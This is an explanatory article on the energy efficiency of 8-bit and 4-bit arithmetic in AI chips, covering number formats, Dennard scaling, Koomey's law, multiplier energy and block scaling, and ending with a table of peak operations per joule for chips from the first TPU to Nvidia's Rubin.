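# Energy efficiency of 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic for AI, and how its growth compares with Moore's law

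## What is being measured, and what does Moore's law say?

The energy efficiency of a chip's arithmetic is the number of calculations it performs per unit of electrical energy. In artificial intelligence, most of these calculations are multiplications and additions, and AI chips increasingly do them on numbers 8 or 4 bits long, where a scientific computer would use 64. Progress in chips is usually measured against Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Moore's law does not describe energy use, and comparing it with growth in energy efficiency also depends on whether one measures 8-bit arithmetic throughout or lets the numbers get shorter over time.

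AI chips, such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's TPUs, do very large amounts of simple arithmetic in parallel. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), one such chip draws around 1,000 watts under full load, and all AI data centres together had a power capacity of tens of gigawatts by late 2025. Where electricity is the limit, the work done per unit of energy determines how much computing a site can deliver.

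### Operations, joules and watts

An operation is one multiplication or one addition. Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices, which means repeatedly multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total. Engineers call this step a multiply-accumulate, and it counts as two operations. Some chip designers count it as one, so their figures need doubling before they can be compared with others. An operation on floating-point numbers (explained below) is often called a FLOP, and "TOPS" on a data sheet means trillions of operations per second.

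The joule is the standard unit of energy and the watt the standard unit of power. In the official table, which the European Patent Office's *SI derived units* reproduces, a joule is a newton metre, the work done by a force of one newton over one metre, and a watt is one joule per second. Chip makers publish speed and power, and dividing one by the other gives operations per joule because the seconds cancel:

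(operations ÷ second) ÷ (joules ÷ second) = operations ÷ joule

Operations per second per watt and operations per joule are therefore the same quantity. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) lists Nvidia's H100 chip at 3,958 trillion operations per second and 700 watts, or 5.65 trillion operations per joule. That speed is a "sparse" figure, which assumes that half the numbers are zero, in a certain pattern, and that the chip skips them. The "dense" figure, for which the chip carries out every multiplication, is half as large, about 2.8 trillion operations per joule, or 0.35 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. Dense figures are better for comparisons over time because older chips could not skip zeros.

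The 700 watts is the chip's rated power, or thermal design power (TDP), which it is designed to draw under sustained load. Peak efficiency is the data-sheet speed divided by rated power. Achieved efficiency is measured while a real model runs. It is usually lower, because the arithmetic units sometimes sit idle and data movement (carrying numbers between memory, chips and arithmetic units) often uses more energy than the arithmetic itself. Computing capacity is also counted in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one H100.

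### How a chip stores a number

A string of *n* bits, each 0 or 1, has 2ⁿ possible patterns: about 4.3 billion for 32 bits, 65,536 for 16 bits, 256 for 8 bits and 16 for 4 bits. A number format, or precision, sets the number of bits and the value each pattern represents. Here, low precision means 8 bits or fewer, and quantization means converting a model's numbers to a format with fewer bits.

Integer formats space their values evenly. In two's complement, the usual scheme, the leading bit of an 8-bit integer (INT8) counts as −128 and the other seven count as 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so the values run from −128 to 127. A 4-bit integer (INT4) runs from −8 to 7. Multiplying every value by a fixed scale changes the range but keeps the spacing even. *OCP Microscaling Formats (MX) Specification* (Rouhani, Garegrat and colleagues, 2023), an industry standard from seven companies including Nvidia,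 AMD and Microsoft, divides each INT8 value by 64, which gives numbers from about −2 to about 2 in steps of 1/64.

Floating-point formats work like scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, some bits hold an exponent (a power of two), and the rest hold the mantissa, the fractional digits that place a value between one power of two and the next. For the 8-, 6- and 4-bit floats in their standard, Rouhani and colleagues turn the three fields into a value with two rules:

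- if E > 0, value = (−1)^S × 2^(E − bias) × (1 + M ÷ 2^m)
- if E = 0, value = (−1)^S × 2^(1 − bias) × (M ÷ 2^m)

S, E and M are the sign, exponent and mantissa fields read as whole numbers, and m is the number of mantissa bits. Each format has a constant bias, which lets the exponent go below zero. The second rule covers zero and the small values next to it, known as subnormal numbers. The 8-bit formats reserve a few bit patterns for infinity or for "not a number", the result of an invalid calculation.

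The label ExMy gives the split: E4M3 has four exponent bits, three mantissa bits and a sign.

| Format | Sign bits | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1 | 8 | 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| FP16 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 |
| BF16 | 1 | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 1 | 5 | 2 | 57,344 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 1 | 4 | 3 | 448 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

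Exponent bits determine a format's range and mantissa bits determine its precision, and a short format has few of either. BF16 keeps the range of FP32 in half the bits by giving up precision. The two FP8 formats involve a similar trade-off. The largest E5M2 value is 128 times the largest E4M3 value, but E5M2 has only four steps between consecutive powers of two, while E4M3 has eight.

At 4 bits the format is small enough to write out in full. The bias of E2M1 is 1, and these are its patterns with the sign bit left off, as ONNX's *Float stored in 4 bits* (documentation for a common file format for AI models) lists them:

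| Exponent and mantissa bits | Working | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 00 0 | 2⁰ × 0 | 0 |
| 00 1 | 2⁰ × 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 01 0 | 2⁰ × 1 | 1 |
| 01 1 | 2⁰ × 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 0 | 2¹ × 1 | 2 |
| 10 1 | 2¹ × 1.5 | 3 |
| 11 0 | 2² × 1 | 4 |
| 11 1 | 2² × 1.5 | 6 |

With the sign bit included, the complete set of values is −6, −4, −3, −2, −1.5, −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. The sixteen bit patterns give fifteen distinct values because zero appears with both signs. Any other number is rounded to one of these values. For example, 2.4 becomes 2, and 5, which is halfway between 4 and 6, becomes 4 because ties go to the value whose last bit is 0. Anything above 6 becomes 6. This range is too narrow to be of much use alone, so chips extend it with block scaling, in which a small group of numbers shares one stored scale factor.

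The name of a format on a data sheet describes the numbers being multiplied, but the running total normally has more bits. Rouhani and colleagues recommend a 32-bit result for a sum of products even when the inputs are 4 bits long, so a "4-bit operation" is not 4-bit throughout. There is also no single agreed set of short floating-point formats yet. *Novel Aspects of IEEE SA P3109 Arithmetic Formats for Machine Learning* (Fitzgibbon, Wintersteiger and Sarnoff, 2026) describes a draft standard from the engineering body IEEE that covers a family of formats, which can differ in width, precision and whether they include a sign or infinities. Two chips marketed as supporting "FP8" may therefore differ in detail. The number of bits matters more for energy than these details do, and comparisons of 8-bit arithmetic often have to use INT8 for an older chip and FP8 for a newer one.

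### Moore's law counts components

Gordon Moore, then director of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, forecast the number of components per chip that would minimize the cost of each component (*Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, 1965). Adding components spreads the cost of the package over more of them, but also makes the chip more likely to come out of the factory faulty, so at any given time some number gives the lowest cost per component. Moore put that number at 50 in 1965 and estimated that it was doubling every year and would reach 65,000 by 1975.

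Ten years later, in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) split the roughly 65,000-fold growth in components per chip since 1959 into three parts: chips had become about 20 times larger in area, finer lines had packed components about 32 times more densely, and better circuit and device design accounted for the remaining factor of about 100. He thought design improvements could add perhaps another factor of four, and he expected growth to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade, which is the rate people now mean by Moore's law.

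None of this is about speed or energy. Of Moore's three sources of growth, only finer lines make each transistor smaller and so reduce the energy needed to switch it. A chip of twice the area has twice the transistors but, at the same speed and voltage, also draws about twice the power, so its operations per joule stay about the same.

Some writers give growth as a percentage a year and others as a doubling time. A quantity that grows by a fraction *g* each year stands at (1 + *g*)ᵗ times its starting value after *t* years. Setting that equal to 2 and solving for *t* gives

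doubling time in years = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *g*)

| Growth a year | Doubling time | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5.0 years | 4-fold |
| 27% | 2.9 years | 11-fold |
| 41% | 2.0 years | 31-fold |
| 55% | 1.6 years | 80-fold |

Moore's law corresponds to the 41% row. Converting between growth rates and doubling times is worthwhile even with good sources, because their figures can be inconsistent. Epoch AI reports that the efficiency of leading AI chips improves by roughly 40% a year and doubles about every 2.7 years. But growth of 40% a year means doubling every 2.1 years, which is level with Moore's law, while doubling every 2.7 years means growth of 29% a year, which is well below it.

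### Dennard scaling, and how energy came apart from transistor count

For about thirty years, smaller transistors brought better energy efficiency under a set of rules called Dennard scaling. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) worked out what happens to a MOSFET, the kind of transistor now in nearly every digital chip, when a designer divides all its dimensions and voltages by the same factor κ (kappa). They built test devices with κ = 5, and when they rescaled the axes, the small transistor's electrical curves closely matched those of the large one.

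National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) sets out the consequences for a typical generation, in which κ is about 1.4. A gate, the small group of transistors that performs one logical step, takes up 1/κ² of its former area, so twice as many fit on the chip. Each gate switches κ times faster. The energy of one switch is proportional to capacitance (the charge a wire or gate holds per volt) times the square of the supply voltage. Capacitance falls by κ and the squared voltage by κ², so each switch takes κ³ less energy, about 2.7 times less. Power per unit of chip area is then

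gates per area × capacitance × clock rate × voltage² = κ² × (1/κ) × κ × (1/κ²) = 1

Under these rules, each new generation of chip has twice as many gates, running 1.4 times as fast, and gives off the same heat as the last. If a generation takes two years, energy per switch halves about every 16 months, while the transistor count doubles every 24 months. Energy efficiency should therefore have improved faster than Moore's law.

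On a logarithmic scale, two thirds of that saving comes from lowering the voltage. If the voltage stays fixed, energy per switch falls only by a factor of κ each generation, so it halves every four years and efficiency grows 19% a year. Power per unit area also doubles each generation at fixed voltage if the clock keeps speeding up. These are idealised figures calculated from the formula, not measurements.

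From the mid-1990s, supply voltage fell roughly in step with the size of the smallest features. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues found in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that it barely moved from the 130-nanometre manufacturing process onward. They explained that when a transistor's threshold voltage, at which it turns on, cannot be reduced, lowering the supply voltage saves energy only by making circuits slower. The threshold is hard to reduce because a small current leaks through the transistor even below it. This leakage grows exponentially as the threshold comes down, at a rate set by temperature, which miniaturisation does not change. Dennard and colleagues noted in 1974 that this behaviour does not scale, and by 2005 it was the main obstacle to lowering the voltage further.

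Sources differ on when Dennard scaling ended. Koomey, in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, puts it at around 2000, while The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) puts it at 2007, the year processor clocks stopped getting faster. The dates seem to mark two stages of one process, since voltage levelled off first and clock rates reached the limit of how much heat a cooling system could remove some years later. The industry had not strictly followed Dennard's scaling rules even before then. Horowitz and colleagues describe four generations of chips that all ran at 5 volts, and a 30-fold rise in power density from the mid-1980s on, much of it because designers raised clock rates faster than the transistors alone allowed.

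Katti and colleagues show that transistor counts kept growing, from over 100 million per processor in the mid-2000s to more than 10 billion in 2020. Clock rates stayed at 3 to 4 billion cycles a second over that period. Since the mid-2000s, doubling the number of transistors has no longer doubled operations per joule.

### Koomey's law

Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher, measured efficiency directly and reported in *Why we can expect ever more amazing mobile computing devices* (2010) that the computations a machine could do per kilowatt-hour (3.6 million joules) had doubled every 1.6 years since the 1940s. That is about 54% a year, which is faster than Moore's law, and the trend began before chips existed. It became known as Koomey's law.

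When Koomey reanalyzed the same data for only the years after 2000, he found a doubling time of 2.6 years, or growth of about 31% a year. Later figures from the chip maker AMD for 2008 to 2016 matched this slower trend almost exactly. Koomey (2017), in *Our analysis of the electricity intensity of networks was published last month*, attributes the change to the end of the voltage reductions. Both rates are for machines at peak output. A typical office computer is idle most of the day, and Koomey and Samuel Naffziger of AMD found that efficiency in typical use improved faster than efficiency at peak output over the same eight years. That gain is of little help to an AI chip that runs around the clock.

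A newer estimate of efficiency growth is somewhat higher but still below Moore's law. Prieto, Prieto and Escobar (2024), in *Evolution of Computing Energy Efficiency*, studied high-performance computers from 2008 to 2023 and found that the best efficiency doubled every 2.29 years, or 35% a year, while performance doubled every 1.85 years. When performance grows faster than efficiency, power use rises. The standard benchmark for ranking such computers uses 64-bit numbers, so these gains did not come from shorter formats.

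### Two ways to draw the trend

AI chips have also become more efficient by switching to shorter number formats, and a growth rate can either include or exclude that gain. The fixed-format trend is the growth in operations per joule within one number format, for example comparing 8-bit with 8-bit, so it excludes the gain from switching. The lowest-format trend measures each chip in the shortest format it supports that is in use for AI, which might be 16 bits for one chip, 8 for its successor and 4 for the one after that.

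A fixed-format trend includes only the efficiency gains from better transistors and chip design, while a lowest-format trend also includes a jump each time the industry adopts a shorter number format. The same chips can therefore improve more slowly than Moore's law's 41% a year on the first measure and faster on the second.

*Trends in Energy Estimates for Computing in AI/Machine Learning Accelerators* (Shankar and Reuther, 2022) divides rated power by peak speed for 28 AI chips, in a survey covering 2012 to 2022. In 32-bit floating point, the least efficient chip needed 63 picojoules per operation and the most efficient 4.8, a 13-fold difference. Moore's law over a decade gives about 32-fold. The best chip at 8-bit integer arithmetic needed only 0.2 picojoules, about 315 times less than the worst 32-bit figure. The 13-fold and 315-fold gaps are between the best and worst chips, and are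 not growth rates. Part of each gap also comes from chip design, since Shankar and Reuther found larger differences between architectures in a single year than between technologies across the decade. The lowest 4-bit figure in their data, 0.25 picojoules, was slightly worse than the lowest 8-bit one, so a chip using a shorter format does not necessarily need less energy per operation than another chip using a longer one.

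## Why does a shorter number need less energy?

A shorter number needs less energy mainly because the circuit that multiplies it is much smaller. A multiplier's size grows roughly with the square of the number's length, so halving the length removes about three quarters of the circuit. The rest of the chip shrinks only in proportion to the number of bits, or not at all, so the saving on a whole chip is closer to half. This saving accounts for the difference between the lowest-format trend and the fixed-format trend.

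### Counting the steps in a multiplication

A digital multiplier works like long multiplication on paper. Each bit of one number multiplies every bit of the other, which gives one row of partial products per bit, and adders then sum the rows. Multiplying two single bits takes one AND gate, whose output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. With 4-bit unsigned numbers, 13 × 11 looks like this:

```
      1101      13
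    × 1011      11
    ------
      1101      13 × 1
     1101       13 × 1, shifted one place
    0000        13 × 0, shifted two places
   1101         13 × 1, shifted three places
  --------
  10001111      143
```

The four rows hold 4 × 4 = 16 one-bit products. Combining the rows takes three additions, and in the simplest layout each addition uses four adder cells, for a total of 12. An 8-bit multiplication has eight rows of eight, or 64 one-bit products, and needs seven additions of eight cells each, or 56 cells. Doubling the length therefore multiplies the number of AND gates by 4 and the number of adder cells by almost 5. Commercial multipliers use layouts with fewer cells, but *Neural Network Quantization & Number Formats From First Principles* (Patel, 2024) gives the same rule of thumb: for *n*-bit numbers, the work in a multiplier grows with *n*², and the work in an adder with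 *n*. The number of wires and memory cells also grows with *n*, since each bit needs one of each.

Energy use rises with these counts because each transistor uses a little energy when it switches. Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems*, estimate that a current transistor uses 30 to 50 attojoules per switch (an attojoule is a millionth of a picojoule). They estimate that a multiply-accumulate uses the energy of thousands of these switches, plus the energy used by the wiring between the transistors.

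In a floating-point format only the mantissas go through the multiplier. The exponents need just a short addition, and the sign needs a single gate. The multiplier handles one bit more than the format stores, because every normal floating-point number has a leading 1 that the chip does not need to keep in memory. The counts come out as follows:

| Format | Length multiplied | One-bit products |
|---|---|---|
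| FP32 | 24 × 24 | 576 |
| FP16 | 11 × 11 | 121 |
| BF16 | 8 × 8 | 64 |
| INT8 | 8 × 8 | 64 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 × 4 | 16 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 3 × 3 | 9 |
| INT4 | 4 × 4 | 16 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 × 2 | 4 |

By this count, an FP8 multiplication should need far less energy than an INT8 one. However, the addition that follows it needs more energy than its INT8 counterpart, which usually makes the total higher for FP8.

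### Energy per operation, from 2014 to now

Chip designers most often cite the energy figures from Mark Horowitz of Stanford University. His paper *Computing's energy problem (and what we can do about it)* (2014) estimated the energy of common operations on a 45-nanometre manufacturing process. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, later added circuit areas, and the table follows his *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023). DRAM is the main memory, which sits on separate chips.

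| Operation | Energy (picojoules) | Area (square micrometres) |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integer addition | 0.03 | 36 |
| 32-bit integer addition | 0.1 | 137 |
| 8-bit integer multiplication | 0.2 | 282 |
| 32-bit integer multiplication | 3.1 | 3,495 |
| 16-bit floating-point addition | 0.4 | 1,360 |
| 32-bit floating-point addition | 0.9 | 4,184 |
| 16-bit floating-point multiplication | 1.1 | 1,640 |
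| 32-bit floating-point multiplication | 3.7 | 7,700 |
| Reading 32 bits from a small on-chip memory | 5 | n/a |
| Reading 32 bits from DRAM | 640 | n/a |

The integer rows fit the theory well. Increasing the length fourfold, from 8 to 32 bits, raises the energy of an addition by a factor of 3.3 and that of a multiplication by a factor of 15.5, close to the 16 that the square rule predicts. The floating-point rows fit less well. A multiplication and an addition together take 4.6 picojoules at 32 bits and 1.5 picojoules at 16 bits, so halving the length cuts the energy to about a third.

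In the table, memory accesses take much more energy than arithmetic. Reading 32 bits from DRAM takes as much energy as 3,200 8-bit multiplications. Hennessy's *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* gives 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules for a DRAM access, also from Horowitz. The lower figure is about twice the 640 picojoules for a 32-bit read, which would fit a 64-bit access.

These numbers are now old, and the energy needed for arithmetic, memory and wiring has since fallen at different rates. *Ten Lessons from Three Generations of Google TPUs* (McLellan, 2021) summarizes an update by Google engineers for a 7-nanometre process. The average operation took 2.6 times less energy than at 45 nanometres. The energy needed to read on-chip memory fell by a factor of only 1.3 to 2.4, and the energy needed to send a bit along a given length of wire fell by a factor of less than two. DRAM energy fell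 by a factor of 6.3, mostly because manufacturers began stacking memory chips beside the processor.

*Energy Efficiency and AI Hardware* (Dally, 2023) gives more recent round numbers: about 1 femtojoule (a thousandth of a picojoule) per bit for an addition, 50 per bit for a small on-chip memory, and 100 per bit for each millimetre of wire. An 8-bit addition then takes 8 femtojoules, just over a quarter of the figure in Horowitz's table. Moving an 8-bit number one millimetre takes 800 femtojoules, a hundred times as much as adding it. Shortening the number to 4 bits halves both energies, a smaller saving than the fourfold reduction for the multiplier.

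### Why the saving is nearer twofold than fourfold

A chip adds each product to a running total, which has to be much longer than the numbers being multiplied. According to *FP8 versus INT8 for efficient deep learning inference* (2023), a study from the chip maker Qualcomm, an INT8 unit needs a 27-bit running total, with 15 bits for a product and 12 more so that it can add thousands of products without overflowing. A unit with 4-bit inputs needs the same 12 extra bits.

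By Horowitz's figures, an 8-bit multiplication takes 0.2 picojoules and a 32-bit addition takes 0.1, so doing one after the other takes 0.3. By the square rule, a 4-bit multiplication would take 0.05 picojoules, and the same 32-bit addition would bring the total to 0.15. The multiplication would use a quarter of the energy it did at 8 bits, but the whole step would still use half. At 2 bits, the addition would account for nearly 90% of the energy, so each further halving of the bit width would save less than the one before.

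Keeping the total in floating point takes even more energy. Before adding two floating-point numbers, a circuit has to compare their exponents and shift one mantissa to line up with the other. Afterwards it has to shift the result into standard form and round it. In the Qualcomm study, an FP8 multiply-accumulate unit needed 53% more logic gates than an INT8 unit when the total had 16 bits, and 183% more when the total was in 32-bit floating point, even though the FP8 unit's multiplier was smaller. A fixed-format comparison that uses INT8 for an old chip and FP8 for a new one may therefore slightly understate the improvement, because FP8 arithmetic is harder.

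*Dual-Precision Floating Point Multiply-Accumulate Processing Engine for AI Applications* (Kumar, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents a unit that handles both FP8 and FP4, and breaks down its power use by stage. The stage that contains the multiplier uses 29% of the power. Aligning, adding and normalizing use 52%, and decoding the inputs and encoding the output use the remaining fifth. The figures come from design software for a 28-nanometre process, not from a manufactured chip. The unit delivers 3.6 trillion operations per joule in FP4 mode and 1.8 trillion in FP8 mode.

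That factor of two comes from the width of the unit's inputs. The unit's 4 × 4 multiplier produces 16 one-bit products, enough for four of the 2 × 2 multiplications that FP4 needs. But each input is 8 bits wide, so it can carry only two FP4 numbers, and half of the multiplier does nothing useful in FP4 mode. Kumar and colleagues use the same power figure for both modes, so their efficiency ratio equals the ratio of the speeds. Any chip that supports both lengths on shared wiring has the same limit, unless its designers add wider connections to feed the extra multipliers.

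In *INT v.s. FP*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) modelled separate matrix units for each format at equal speed. A 4-bit floating-point unit used 0.55 times as much energy as an 8-bit floating-point unit, an 8-bit integer unit 0.63 times as much, and a 4-bit integer unit 0.34 times as much. Halving the bits cuts energy use by a factor of about 1.8 in both families, and using integers instead of floating point at the same length cuts it by a further factor of about 1.6.

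Larger savings are possible in an isolated circuit. *Splice-Core* (2026) cites an integer matrix engine that used 25.70 nanojoules for a fixed task at 8 bits and 7.06 nanojoules at 4 bits, a 3.6-fold reduction. These figures exclude the memory, control and long-distance wiring of a full chip.

Nvidia's own figures also suggest a factor of two for the last halving, from 8 bits to 4. Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, credits shorter formats with a 16-fold gain in speed per chip from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers, and a 32-fold gain from 32-bit to 4-bit. In a Singapore lecture, Dally (2026), in *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, put the gains from the three halvings at four, four and "almost 4x", but gave the same total of 32. Three fourfold gains would make 64, so "almost 4x" fits the multiplier circuit better than the finished chip.

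### Spreading the cost of instructions

Before a processor can do arithmetic, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and collect the numbers it refers to. These steps take the same energy whether the numbers are long or short. In an ordinary processor, they use nearly all of the energy. Dally's 2023 talk describes an Arm processor that uses 250 picojoules on an instruction whose actual work, a 16-bit addition, takes 0.032 picojoules.

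Graphics processors have simpler control circuits. Dally estimates that these use about 30 picojoules per instruction, adjusted to the 45-nanometre process of Horowitz's table, which is still 20 times the energy of a 16-bit multiply-add. Nvidia reduced this overhead per calculation by making each instruction do more. A 2015 generation of chips added an instruction that performs four multiplications and four additions. An instruction introduced in 2017 multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices and adds the result to a third, which takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions. Nvidia calls the circuits that carry out such instructions tensor cores.

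| Instruction | Arithmetic (picojoules) | Control (picojoules) | Control as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit multiply-add | 1.5 | 30 | 95% |
| Four 16-bit multiply-adds | 6 | 30 | 83% |
| 16-bit matrix instruction | 110 | 30 | 21% |
| 8-bit matrix instruction | 160 | 30 | 16% |

Dally's slides give 2,000% and 500% for the first two rows because he divides the control energy by the arithmetic energy alone. In the 2026 lecture he said the overhead in the chips Nvidia now ships is about 11%.

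Without matrix instructions, short formats would save almost no energy. Replacing one 16-bit multiply-add (1.5 picojoules) with an 8-bit one (0.3 picojoules) lowers the energy of the whole instruction by only 4%, from 31.5 to 30.3 picojoules. In the 4 × 4 matrix instruction, the same change lowers the total nearly threefold, from 140 to about 49 picojoules. But control would then make up about 60% of the total, so designers have to enlarge the matrices as they shorten the numbers. This is why the 8-bit instruction in the table performs more arithmetic than the 16-bit one.

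Google's TPUs take the idea further. The first version had a grid of 256 × 256 multiply-accumulate units, called a systolic array, in which numbers enter at the edges and pass from each unit to its neighbour. One number read from memory can therefore be used in up to 256 multiplications, and the units need hardly any control logic. Jouppi (2025), in *Architectures for the AI Era*, reports that the array reuses each piece of fetched data more than 100 times and reduces the energy overhead per operation more than tenfold. However, the savings depend on multiplying large matrices.

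### Block scaling

The largest FP4 value is 6 and the smallest above zero is 0.5, a ratio of only 12. If a whole matrix shared one scale factor, a few unusually large numbers would cause most of the others to round to zero. Block scaling gives each small group of numbers its own scale factor, so an unusually large number affects only its own group.

Current chips use two versions. MXFP4, from the industry standard of Rouhani and colleagues, gives each group of 32 numbers an 8-bit scale that is always a power of two. NVFP4, which Nvidia introduced with its Blackwell chips, uses groups of 16 and an 8-bit scale in the E4M3 format. It also uses one 32-bit factor for the whole matrix to keep the 8-bit scales within range.

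Suppose the largest number in a group is 0.1. The ideal scale for mapping it to 6 is 0.1 ÷ 6, or about 0.0167. MXFP4 requires a power of two, and the next one up is 1/32, or 0.03125. Dividing 0.1 by that scale gives 3.2, which rounds to 3 and is restored as 0.094. No number in the group reaches 4 or 6, so part of an already small set of values goes unused. An NVFP4 scale can come within about 6% of the ideal because E4M3 has finer steps.

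The scale factors take up space, and spreading them over the group gives the effective length of each number:

bits per number = bits per value + (bits per scale ÷ numbers per group)

| Format | Numbers per group | Scale | Effective bits per number |
|---|---|---|---|
| MXFP8 | 32 | 8-bit power of two | 8 + 8/32 = 8.25 |
| MXFP4 | 32 | 8-bit power of two | 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 |
| NVFP4 | 16 | 8-bit E4M3 | 4 + 8/16 = 4.5 |

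NVFP4's extra 32-bit scale factor is shared by so many numbers that it adds almost nothing to the size of each. With all its scale factors counted, an NVFP4 number takes 12.5% more bits to store or transmit than a plain 4-bit number. Switching from MXFP8 to NVFP4 cuts the number of bits by a factor of 1.83, or slightly less than half.

The extra arithmetic is small because the scale is the same for the whole group. If *s* and *t* are the scales of two groups, and *a* and *b* their 4-bit values, then

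(*s a*₁)(*t b*₁) + (*s a*₂)(*t b*₂) + … = *s t* × (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + …)

The chip can multiply and add the short values first and apply the scales once at the end. MXFP4's scales are powers of two, so the chip can multiply two of them by adding their exponents and apply the result with only a shift. NVFP4 requires a full multiplication for this step and requires it twice as often.

Few measurements of the energy overhead of scaling have been published. The clearest comes from an Nvidia research chip. *A 95.6-TOPS/W Deep Learning Inference Accelerator* (Keller, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2023) describes the chip, which has one scale for every 64 numbers. Dally, who worked on it, puts the overhead at 0.8%. NVFP4 has four times as many scales for the same amount of data. If the overhead rose in proportion, it would be about 3%, which is still small next to the saving from halving the bits.

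### A 4-bit chip at 95.6 trillion operations per joule

The title of Keller and colleagues' paper gives an efficiency far above that of any chip mentioned so far. Nvidia's H100 performs 2.8 trillion dense 8-bit operations per joule and is made with the same 5-nanometre class of manufacturing process, so better transistors cannot explain the difference.

The research chip measures 0.153 square millimetres and can do 1,024 multiply-accumulates per clock cycle at 4 bits, or 512 at 8 bits. In 4-bit mode, each unit multiplies 64 pairs of numbers, sums the 8-bit products, and adds the 14-bit result to a 24-bit total. Doing the long addition only once per 64 products avoids much of the energy use that limits simpler designs. The 8-bit mode reached 39.1 trillion operations per joule under the same conditions, so halving the bits made the chip 2.4 times as efficient. 4-bit arithmetic without block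 scaling reached 91.1 trillion, but in Dally's results it lost 80 points of accuracy on a reading test where the block-scaled version lost 0.7.

Much of the chip's efficiency of 95.6 TOPS/W comes from low voltage. Keller and colleagues measured it at 0.46 volts, the lowest setting in the chip's range. Energy per switch grows with the square of the voltage, so raising the voltage to the nominal 0.67 volts should divide the efficiency by (0.67 ÷ 0.46)² = 2.1 and give about 45. They measured 38.7 with the chip running BERT, a small language model from 2018. Some of the difference may come from the workload, since the 95.6 was for a single benchmark layer. At the maximum of 1.05 volts, the same rule gives 18, close to the lower figure in the title of the team's earlier paper, *A 17–95.6 TOPS/W Deep Learning Inference Accelerator*.

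Low voltage also makes a chip slow. The clock runs at 152 million cycles a second at the lowest voltage in the range and 1,760 million at the highest. At 0.46 volts the chip does about 0.3 trillion operations a second on roughly 3 milliwatts. A company that ran its chips at this voltage would get less than a tenth of their top speed, and would have to make and sell more than ten times as much silicon for the same capacity.

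The test data also improved the result, because half of the numbers in the input matrices were zero. If the zeros fall independently in the two matrices, three quarters of the products are zero, and a multiplier uses less energy when its inputs are zero because fewer of its transistors switch. The 95.6 figure is dense in the sense that the chip performed those multiplications and they were included as operations, but a matrix without zeros would take more energy. Four other research chips in the paper's comparison, all at 0.55 to 0.6 volts, reached between 6.8 and 17.5 trillion operations per joule. Their designers did not report how many of the inputs were zero.

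The chip is also a much smaller system than a commercial product, with 141 kilobytes of memory. The H100's 700 watts include power for up to 94 gigabytes of DRAM, connections to other chips at 900 gigabytes a second, and the control circuits that let it run any program.

Comparing the research chip with the H100 at 8 bits shows roughly how much each cause contributes. When running BERT at 0.67 volts, the research chip was 2.3 times less efficient at 8 bits than at 4, performing about 17 trillion 8-bit operations per joule. Raising the voltage and running a full model therefore account for a factor of 2.4 in the 14-fold gap between the research chip's 39.1 trillion operations per joule and the H100's 2.8 trillion. The remaining factor of six comes from everything else a product has to power and from how the two figures were obtained. The H100 figure is its data-sheet speed divided by its rated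 power, while the research figure was measured on favourable data.

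## How fast have 8-bit and 4-bit operations per joule grown?

At a fixed length of 8 bits, peak efficiency rose from 1.2 trillion operations per joule in Google's first TPU (2015) to 9.7 trillion in Nvidia's Rubin (2026), or 21% a year. Growth is faster if the format is allowed to get shorter over time. Nvidia's V100 (2017) reached 0.42 trillion operations per joule at 16 bits, its best format for AI, and Rubin reaches 19.4 trillion at 4 bits, or growth of 53% a year. Both rates depend heavily on the starting chip, and including Rubin raises both because its designers favoured short formats much more than before.

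### The figures chip by chip

The table below gives each chip's peak efficiency for dense arithmetic. The B200's speeds and power rating come from Nvidia's Blackwell data sheet (2026).

| Chip | Year | Process | Rated power (watts) | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU (first) | 2015 | 28 nm | 75 | n/a | 1.23 | n/a |
| Nvidia V100 | 2017 | 12 nm | 300 | 0.42 | 0.21 | n/a |
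| Nvidia T4 | 2018 | 12 nm | 70 | 0.93 | 1.86 | 3.71 |
| Huawei Ascend 910 | 2019 | 7 nm | 310 | 0.83 | 1.65 | n/a |
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 7 nm | 400 | 0.78 | 1.56 | 3.12 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 5 nm class | 700 | 1.41 | 2.83 | n/a |
| Nvidia B200 | 2024 | 5 nm class | 1,000 | 2.25 | 4.50 | 9.00 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 5 nm class | 1,100 | 2.05 | 4.09 | 12.3 |
| AMD MI355X | 2025 | 3 nm | 1,400 | 1.80 | 3.60 | 7.19 |
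| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | 3 nm | 1,800 (assumed) | 2.22 | 9.72 | 19.4 |

*The last three columns are in trillions of dense operations per joule.*

The 8-bit column uses INT8 up to the A100 and FP8 from the H100 on. The 4-bit column uses INT4 for the T4 and A100 and FP4 for the later chips.

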